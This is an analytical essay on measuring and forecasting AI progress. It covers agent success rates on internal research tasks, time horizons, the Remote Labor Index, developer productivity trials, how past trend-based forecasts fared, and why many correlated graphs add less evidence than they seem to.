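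In November OpenAI published a sequel subtitled *The jagged frontier*, a phrase for AI's habit of doing some tasks easily and failing at others that look no harder to a person. It updated the method and reported how many tasks agents completed with no human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
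|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models are not the only possible explanation.

The mix of tasks affects the overall success rate because agents do much better at some kinds of work than others. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If a team gave its agents equal numbers of both tasks, they would succeed 52 per cent of the time, and if monitoring rose to 70 per cent of the tasks, the same agents would succeed 63 per cent of the time. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew most between January and August. But for a shift towards monitoring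 alone to raise overall success from 25 to 46 per cent, monitoring would have to go from none of the tasks to 39 per cent of them, so the mix probably explains only part of the rise.

Counting only unaided successes also makes agents look less useful than they are. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If 35 tasks in 100 succeed unaided and another 35 succeed after a short correction, the researchers get 70 results, but the unaided success rate is 35 per cent. This helps explain why OpenAI could say in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, while agents working alone still failed at most tasks of a few hours.

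Researchers' use of agents has grown faster than the agents' success. The median researcher's daily use, valued at OpenAI's public prices, rose from over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, partly because of a shift to more expensive models. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months.

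These figures show that researchers find agents valuable, but not how much faster research is going. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than such measures do, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. Figures on delegation outside the company have a similar weakness. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6 per cent of sampled individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had delegated work that would take a person over eight hours. One such request is enough for a user to be counted, even if the agent failed.

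### Naam's comparison

Naam argues against the benchmark trends by comparing 80% horizons. For matched models, the horizon inferred from benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. AI 2027, a well-known 2025 forecast, gave ratios of 111 and 114.

Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This kind of conversion uses models with both an ECI score and a METR horizon to estimate how many ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, then applies that rate to newer models. For example, GPT-5 has an ECI score of 150 and a 50% horizon of 214 minutes, and Claude Fable 5 scores 12.5 points higher. If a doubling takes 5 points, Claude Fable 5 is 2.5 doublings ahead, with a horizon of about 20 hours. If it takes 4 points, roughly the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on METR's revised tasks, the horizon is about 31 hours.

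Naam's conversion gives 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times the central estimate of the internal horizon for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google, so those estimates must be about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

A horizon of 12 minutes can be compatible with 46 per cent success on tasks of two to four hours. A rough calculation from OpenAI's October results gives a similar horizon. It treats the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale, and fits METR's type of curve to the two success rates. The curve reaches 50 per cent at 2.2 hours and 80 per cent at 16 minutes. Success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that only very short tasks reach 80 per cent.

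The ratios of 133 and 177 are probably too high. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. If the 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon, like the other figures in the comparison, it is almost as long as the longest 50% horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November. The ratios of 33 and 41 are more credible. They imply benchmark horizons of six to seven hours if Naam used the same internal estimates throughout.

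*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for the model, finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated but that people remain involved. This is broadly consistent with a large gap between benchmark trends and AI at work.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam responds to three objections: the ECI may be a poor proxy for METR's horizons, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some tasks that researchers delegate may be impossible.

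The ECI conversion can't explain most of the gap, because its 50% estimate of 20 to 31 hours for Claude Fable 5 is close to the 27 hours or less that METR later measured for the best public models. The choice of the 80% level matters more, because 80% horizons are unreliable even on METR's own tasks. At the 50% level, 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours calculated above for OpenAI's agents, although those agents may not have been using the best public model.

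If Anthropic's models were ahead at work, the ratios of 33 and 41 would not change, because they compare each company's models at work with the same models' benchmark results. It would mean only that the best AI at work is better than OpenAI's and Google's data suggest. Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude led, which rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that some of the ratings come from Claude itself. Nobody can convert that share into a task length, so it is unknown whether Anthropic's models have a smaller gap.

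A stronger objection is that some delegated tasks may be impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a method that cannot work, or to find a bug that doesn't exist. METR mostly avoids this problem because it bases task lengths on the times of people who finished the tasks. If a tenth of OpenAI's delegated tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be 26 minutes instead of 16. If a fifth were impossible, it would be 44 minutes, which would still leave a gap of about 12-fold. An 80% horizon can therefore change a lot because of failures that have nothing to do with task length.

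The definition of "human time" could matter even more. METR measures how long newcomers take, and on some tasks they took about ten times as long as METR's own engineers. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who already know the code, a 12-minute task at OpenAI might count as a two-hour task at METR. Together with a high share of impossible tasks, this could account for nearly all of a 33-fold gap. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time "a human" would take, so the size of the effect is a guess.

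The difference in difficulty may also be smaller than the difference in time. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so getting from 12 minutes to 30 could be easy, even though that step covers more than a quarter of the 33-fold gap on a logarithmic scale.

Still, agents are probably worse at real work than at tidy tasks of the same length. Transformer points out that even among METR's original tasks, no model succeeded at more than 30 per cent of the messier half. The internal data add evidence from tasks that nobody designed as a test.

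### A delay or a slower trend

The gap between benchmarks and work can be in level or in growth rate. If the horizon at work is always one thirty-third of the benchmark horizon, both double at the same rate, and the horizon at work reaches any given length log₂ 33 ≈ 5 doublings later. With a doubling every 3.6 months, that is a delay of about 18 months. Halving Naam's ratio of 33 would shorten the delay by one doubling, or 3.6 months.

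If the gap is widening, ability at work is growing more slowly than ability on benchmarks, and the delay keeps getting longer. Suppose agents now succeed 80 per cent of the time at 16-minute tasks. Reaching the same success rate on 40-hour tasks, a full working week, would take about 7.2 doublings of task length. That would take a little over two years if task length doubled every 3.6 months, but more than 11 years if it doubled every 19 months.

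Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark extrapolations predicted. Applying the same rough calculation to OpenAI's March and October results gives two very different answers:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
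| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |

At the 80% level, progress looks very slow, as Naam says. At the 50% level, it is somewhat slower than METR's current trend but faster than the seven-month doubling time METR reported in 2025.

The 50% figures are more reliable than the 80% figures because they are close to the lengths of the tasks OpenAI measured. If the October success rate for the longer tasks had been 33 or 37 per cent instead of 35, the 50% horizon would still be between 2.1 and 2.3 hours. But the 80% horizon would range from about 10 to 24 minutes, a spread much larger than its apparent growth since March.

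There may also be a real difference between the two levels. A user who needs an agent to work unsupervised cares about the 80% horizon or something stricter. Failures caused by missing information or impossible requests, which benchmarks usually leave out, could keep that horizon short even as agents get much better at long tasks.

Changes in what researchers delegate to agents add to the uncertainty. Progress looks slower than it is if researchers give better agents harder problems of the same length, and faster than it is if they learn to avoid problems that agents can't solve. The evidence for a large gap between benchmark results and performance at work is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the gap is widening.

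### The Remote Labor Index

Companies' internal data cover only AI research, and their mix of tasks changes every month. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) instead uses a fixed set of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, 3D modelling and data analysis. Each project consists of the client's brief, the files the freelancer received, and the finished work. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of about 29.

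An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

These freelance projects are quite different from the tasks in a typical test suite, which have answers that a program can check. Freelance clients want something they can use, such as a floor plan or an animated advertisement, and a video with a missing soundtrack is useless to them even if the pictures are good. The projects also have real prices, although the score weights cheap and expensive projects equally.

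The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in its launch announcement. In log-odds, the score rose by about 3.2 a year, compared with at least 3.3 a year for FrontierMath up to June. The rapid improvement in benchmark scores therefore isn't confined to problems with a single correct answer.

A general index such as the ECI is a poor guide to how much freelance work a particular model can do, because the leading models differ more on this work than their ECI scores suggest. GPT-6 Astra is about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI, or about a third of a year's progress at the recent pace, but it completed only about 21 per cent of the projects. Claude Opus 5.5 completed about the same share.

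The projects are still easier to hand over than most jobs. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires conversation with the client or a long wait to see whether it succeeded. Every project also comes with a complete brief, while an employee often has to find out what the brief should be. And because the set is fixed, developers can train their models on similar projects, as with any benchmark.

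### Trials with developers

An agent's success rate doesn't show how much time it saves people. To measure that, METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one.

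Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent. One of the models they used was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which then had the longest horizon on METR's graph, about an hour. A model could therefore do well on METR's tasks without saving experts time on familiar code, and the experts' own impressions of the effect were unreliable.

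That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the models it tested were much weaker than today's. METR tried to update it with a larger trial that began in August 2025. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the original study took 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI, and newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considered these estimates unreliable because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. Some developers refused to join because they might have to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. If a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, using AI would save 25 per cent of the total time. But if the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI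 makes no difference, the trial finds no saving. Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to record. METR thought that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before, but could not say by how much.

A trial can avoid this selection problem by giving everyone AI and varying which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study published in November, randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Each had eight hours of active work to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training, as much as possible. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

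For this task, four months of model progress nearly halved the human time needed, so the benchmark improvement carried over to people's work. However, the task is unusually close to a benchmark because a program can easily time a script. When OpenAI interviewed its own researchers, they still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop".

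## How forecasts from trend lines have turned out

One way to judge how well trend lines predict AI progress is to compare past forecasts based on them with what happened. Most forecasts from the past two years were too low, and a few were too high. One well-known compute trend, extended to the present, would have been wrong by a factor of tens of thousands.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with the results. The forecasters were AI experts, leaders of AI companies, the general public, Todd himself, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and the experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Someone who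 assumed that whatever they promised to deliver within six months would take six to 18 months would have forecast well.

| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
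| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd made the FrontierMath forecast in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of the panel, so the typical member missed by even more. But the gap between 32 and 94 per cent makes the error look larger than it was, because the 94 per cent must come from the corrected test. Faulty problems capped scores on the original test at about 57 per cent, so the same performance there would have earned about 0.94 × 57 = 54 per cent. Todd's forecast was still far too low, since models passed 32 per cent on the original test a year early.

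Todd gives two reasons for these errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is about as large a step as one from 10 to 20. In log-odds, the first is a rise of 0.71 and the second 0.81, while going from 10 to 12 per cent is a rise of only 0.20.

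Forecasts of time horizons depended heavily on which of the two trends forecasters extended. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months, the rate since 2019, would have taken it to 7 hours by November 2026, while doubling every four months, the more recent rate, would have taken it to 32 hours. Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours. The recent trend therefore gave a much better forecast than the longer one, even though the longer one had more data behind it.

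Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, and by October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a famous problem by December 2027 at 7 per cent, partly because finding new ideas seemed likely to be much harder for AI than answering difficult questions with known answers. In this case the steep benchmark trend was a better guide than doubts about whether it would extend to real research.

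Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most of them expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd finds none.

### A forecast of 24 hours

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how a forecaster turns a trend into a range. The longest measured time horizon was then about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and two doublings would have led to 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra therefore started from slightly under 20 hours and raised the median to 24, because the recent trend looked faster. Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. Each of these figures implies a doubling time over the year:

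| Forecast | Growth from 5 hours | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours (20th percentile) | 3× | 7.6 months |
| 24 hours (median) | 4.8× | 5.3 months |
| 40 hours (80th percentile) | 8× | 4.0 months |

The median was close to the 23 hours implied by METR's trend since 2023, which at the time was growth of 4.6× a year. Two weeks later METR published its revised task suite, on which the same trend was 6.9× a year and would have given 35 hours. The change in the test alone raised the extrapolation by about half.

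By March, Cotra thought the forecast of 24 hours was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours and ten months remained for it to double. Cotra now guessed that horizons on tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's revised trend implied only about 60 hours, so this guess assumed that growth would speed up further, perhaps because long projects are easier to divide into parts.

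So far the January forecast looks better than the March one. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is just above Cotra's original median, and doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to about 35 hours by the end of December. A systematic error as large as ErnestScribbler considered plausible would put the true November figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, still well short of 100.

This is less certain because Cotra was forecasting horizons on the suite METR used in early 2026, while METR's November figure comes from new tasks. Models may have longer horizons on the old kind of task, but the old suite can no longer measure them. Cotra had predicted that METR would struggle to make enough new tasks of a similar kind.

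### Forecasts that overshot

OpenAI's 2018 compute study found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months, and this trend shows the risk of extrapolating far ahead. Eight years at that rate is about 28.2 doublings (96 / 3.4), which would have multiplied training compute by about 3 × 10⁸. Growth of 5× a year gives 5⁸, or about 4 × 10⁵, which is roughly 800 times less.

Actual growth from the end of that study was slower still. AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 system at the top of OpenAI's graph, took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The same line extended eight more years would have reached about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra, released almost nine years after AlphaGo Zero, took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶, about 65,000 times less.

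Cost alone would have stopped the trend. Even if the computing that chips provided per dollar had grown 1.5-fold every year, continuing the trend from a $1 million training run in 2018 would have required a run costing about $12 trillion in 2026.

Some recent benchmark forecasts were also too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, report that it rose to 74.5 per cent, which was less than a fifth of the predicted increase. Forecasters in another survey expected 88 per cent by the end of 2025, and the best score was 81.

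Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, calculated that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace in 2025. The AI Futures Project later raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. The scenario's published graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress was only two thirds as fast as the curve on that graph, but slightly faster than the curve the model should have produced. Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. It had the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion.

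Forecasts of a sudden jump did poorly in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls that there were reasonably strong arguments that expanding reinforcement learning could bring an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours, almost two doublings short of eight.

Forecasts of a slowdown have not come true yet either. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after METR's January revision, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR had found no slowdown by November 2026, though the forecast also covers 2027.

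### From trends to dates

Forecasting when AI will reach a milestone takes three numbers: the trend's current level, its growth rate, and the level it must reach. The last is usually the hardest to justify, but a wrong growth rate can make the forecast just as inaccurate.

Cotra's earlier "Bio Anchors" model, which estimated when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, badly underestimated one growth rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the model was close on spending and chip prices but assumed that training methods would improve 30 per cent a year, when the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the actual rate a 243-fold gain. Cotra had said at the time that the assumption was based on very little research.

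The AI Futures Project regularly publishes dates of this kind. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group first estimated the date from METR's time horizons. If growth is steady,

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon).

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

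The formula shows how much each change matters. Suppose the 80% horizon was 3 hours in April 2026 and a year of work is 2,000 hours. Reaching a three-year horizon then takes 11 doublings, or 60 months at the old rate. The faster rate alone reduces this to 44 months, and adding the lower requirement reduces it to 38. These times are longer than Kokotajlo's because progress in the full model speeds up as AI helps with research.

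In August the group began to give most weight to another measure, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1× means no help at all, so the model has the excess over 1 double at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2×, a doubling time of 5 months, and an Automated Coder at 20×. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

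| Change | Months to Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Current uplift 1.2×, near the top of METR's developer trial | 33 |
| Current uplift 4×, as in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 |
| Automated Coder at 32× | 25 |

The result depends most on how much AI helps today, a number that outsiders can't measure and staff are bad at judging.

The forecasts changed in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large acceleration by November had been under 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one.

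The new forecasts are for a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50 per cent chance of reaching it before 2029, and the other authors had expected it later. All of them now think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

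| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

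The five methods agree fairly well, but their forecasts are not independent because they draw heavily on the same recent data from Anthropic. METR's own estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic also has a wide range.

The last method has a further weakness, which is that it relies on the few simulated futures that contained the current speed-up, from a model that gave that speed-up a very low probability. Those futures may have matched the speed-up for the wrong reasons. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, made the predicted date later. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no strong conclusion.

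In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the forecasts give AI too much credit for speeding up progress. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the speedup, but not faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments. In one model, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI.

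Tadepalli also doubts the large speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made every researcher seven times as fast, the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. This fits a rule that a team's speed rises with the square root of its size, so that working seven times as fast takes 49 times as many people. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up only 40 per cent of the team to keep the best models, which by the same rule implies a speed-up of 1 / √0.6 ≈ 1.3. However, OpenAI's question compared its best models with the older GPT-5.2, so the total speed-up from AI must be larger.

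Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with moving the dates earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates can shift such dates a lot. The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a long way in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

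### How much a forecasting record can prove

Todd's results are good evidence that people underestimated AI over those 18 months, but they contain fewer independent tests than the number of questions suggests. Scores in mathematics and programming, time horizons and AI revenue probably all rose partly because reinforcement learning succeeded. A forecaster with an even chance of guessing too low on each of five questions will guess too low on all five one time in 32 if the questions are unrelated, but half the time if the success of reinforcement learning decides every answer.

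All these forecasts also cover a single period, in which progress was faster than before. Anyone who habitually expected acceleration would have done well in that period, with or without good reasons, but would have done badly at forecasting training compute after 2018.

The choice of questions matters too. Forecasting panels tend to ask about things that are easy to measure, such as benchmark scores, which are also the easiest for developers to improve. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the most prominent public predictions. It had settled five by August, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Three of the four failures were predictions by heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site counts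 any missed deadline as a failure, whereas Todd treats a delay of up to a year as a small error, so the same company leaders can look much less accurate on the site's list than on Todd's.

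## Reading many graphs as one argument

Writers who argue that AI is advancing quickly usually show several graphs at once. How much each additional graph strengthens the case depends on whether its errors are independent of the other graphs' errors, and on how the writer chose it.

### Two collections

In the TIME article *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, Henshall (2023) argues that compute, data and algorithms drive AI progress predictably. The charts include training compute, dataset size and benchmark scores relative to human performance. Henshall compares the roughly 700,000 operations used to train the Perceptron Mark I, a 1957 neural network that could tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right, with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The article also cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute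 every nine months, or 2.5× a year. It concludes that experts expect progress to continue "at breakneck speed for at least the next few years".

The compute and data charts support the premise that inputs are growing fast, and the benchmark chart supports the premise that tests show capability rising. No chart of inputs or scores can establish that more input produces more capability. Henshall supports that claim by explaining why extra examples and computation should help a model learn. The claim that the trends will continue rests mainly on Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, who expected companies to keep raising their spending until more compute brought only slight gains. Henshall also reports the main objection at the time, a forecast that high-quality language data would run out by 2026.

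A reader who looks only at the direction of the lines in a collection of graphs can easily miss a mistake in the numbers. Henshall's article gives about a billion data points for LLaMA, Meta's 2023 language model, but Epoch AI lists 370 billion tokens for GPT-3, which came out three years earlier. Either the LLaMA figure is wrong or it uses another unit.

The conclusion turned out to be right, but much of the progress came from reasoning models, which the article did not predict, rather than from the larger training runs its charts suggested. The correct forecast is only weak evidence for the reasoning behind it.

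Epoch AI's dashboard is a collection that its makers keep up to date. On 5 November 2026 it had four growth rates and two single figures:

| Item | Value | Period | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× a year | Since 2020 | Inputs are growing fast |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× a year | Since 2024 | Inputs are growing fast |
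| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× a year | Since 2023 | Inputs are growing fast |
| Largest AI data centre | 1.5 million H100 equivalents | Latest figure | Inputs are already very large |
| Time to build a gigawatt data centre | 2.1 years | Latest figure | Inputs can keep growing |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | 14 points a year | Since September 2024 | Tests show capability rising |

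Epoch AI concludes that the story of AI progress is "dominated by scale". Five of the six items are about inputs, and none relates capability to compute. The capability graph fits the conclusion rather badly, because progress sped up with a new way of training while the leading models' final training runs were growing slowly. Reasoning models may need more compute for experiments and long answers, but the training-compute series leaves out both.

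Both collections have many graphs for some premises and none for others. This matters because the argument fails if any premise is false. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, a study of how scientists combine evidence, points out that a long chain of reasoning is less reliable than its weakest link. If each of the four premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. If more graphs of inputs raise the first premise to 99 per cent, the total rises to 72 per cent, and even certainty about that premise would raise it only to 73 per cent.

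### How much a repeated fact is worth

Suppose a graph favours fast progress by 3 to 1, meaning that fast progress would be three times as likely as slower progress to produce it. Someone who starts at even odds should then give fast progress a probability of 75 per cent. If three such graphs are independent, their ratios multiply to 27 to 1, and the probability rises to 27/28, or 96 per cent. If all three repeat one fact, the odds stay at 3 to 1. Someone who started at 20 per cent would reach 87 per cent with three independent graphs, but only 43 per cent with three that repeat one fact.

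Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, explain that multiplying is legitimate only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Many graphs will rise together if AI really is improving fast, and that doesn't violate this condition. But anything else that pushes several graphs the same way can violate it, such as a flawed test that they all use.

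Most graphs partly overlap in the evidence they provide. Suppose the first graph leaves a reader with odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim. If the second graph, read after the first, multiplies those odds by 1.5, and the third, read after both, multiplies them by 1.2, the final odds are 3 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 5.4 to 1, or a probability of 84 per cent.

A similar calculation works for graphs that each estimate the same growth rate. Suppose n estimates have errors with the same variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

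s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n,

which is what n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates would give. Six series with an average correlation of 0.8 therefore carry the information of 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1.2 independent series. A hundred of them would carry the information of only 1.25, so two graphs with unrelated errors are worth more than a hundred with closely related ones.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out this loss of information in general in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. The result, which Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) call surprising in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, is that an extra expert whose opinion correlates with those of the existing experts usually adds very little.

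The 0.8 is only an illustration, because the errors in AI graphs are unknown. Using the correlation between benchmark scores instead would be a mistake, because it mixes real differences in ability with shared errors. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between models' scores on 17 benchmarks, but its *Benchmark scores are well correlated* also warns that benchmarks covering a long period correlate more strongly, since models released years apart differ on almost any task.

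### What the graphs share

Many input graphs record the same spending. When AI companies buy more chips, the purchases appear first in chip sales, then in the size of data centres, and later in training compute. Including graphs of all three means counting one investment boom several times. The graphs are still useful together for timing, because chip sales give an early indication of how much compute developers will have.

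Other graphs are linked by arithmetic. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* reports that the number of parameters in AI models has roughly doubled every year since 2010. Language datasets grew about 2.4× a year over a similar period. Since training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, these two rates imply compute growth of 2 × 2.4 = 4.8× a year, close to the 4–5× that Epoch AI measured. Graphs of parameters, data and compute therefore provide about two pieces of evidence rather than three, and even those two are related because larger datasets typically need larger models.

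Analysts also calculate some series from others. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* includes compute figures that Epoch AI estimated from benchmark scores. A graph of effective compute can be little more than benchmark scores converted to different units.

Output graphs share tests. For example, Epoch AI's index, the ECI, includes METR's time horizon and several versions of FrontierMath among its benchmarks. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* recommends METR's graph to policymakers who have time for only one indicator, and cites the ECI as pointing in a similar direction. The ECI gives METR's graph some support, but less than a measurement with its own tests would. Both graphs would also mislead in the same way if newer tests had exaggerated the speed-up of 2024. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* calls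 benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models", since people design new tests around what current models can and can't do.

Nearly all the output graphs also have models in common. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on the ECI and 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index in the same month. A general improvement in the model would raise both scores, but training on tasks like those in the tests could also inflate both. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component common to many benchmarks and a much smaller one that was only borderline significant. Ten benchmark graphs of the same models are therefore much closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

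### Why rising lines correlate

It is risky to conclude from a graph of compute next to a graph of capability that one drives the other, because unrelated quantities can also trend together. The statistician Udny Yule, in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), compared the Church of England's share of all marriages with the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation was 0.95. Yule called this correlation "sheer nonsense", even though by the usual test the odds against getting it by chance were many millions to one.

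The test fails because it treats the 46 years as 46 independent observations. Each year's figure starts close to the last one, so the data contain far fewer. Yule illustrated the problem with two regular waves, one a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero, but over a short stretch each wave is almost a straight line, so the correlation is nearly always close to +1 or −1. A few years of AI data could be such a stretch.

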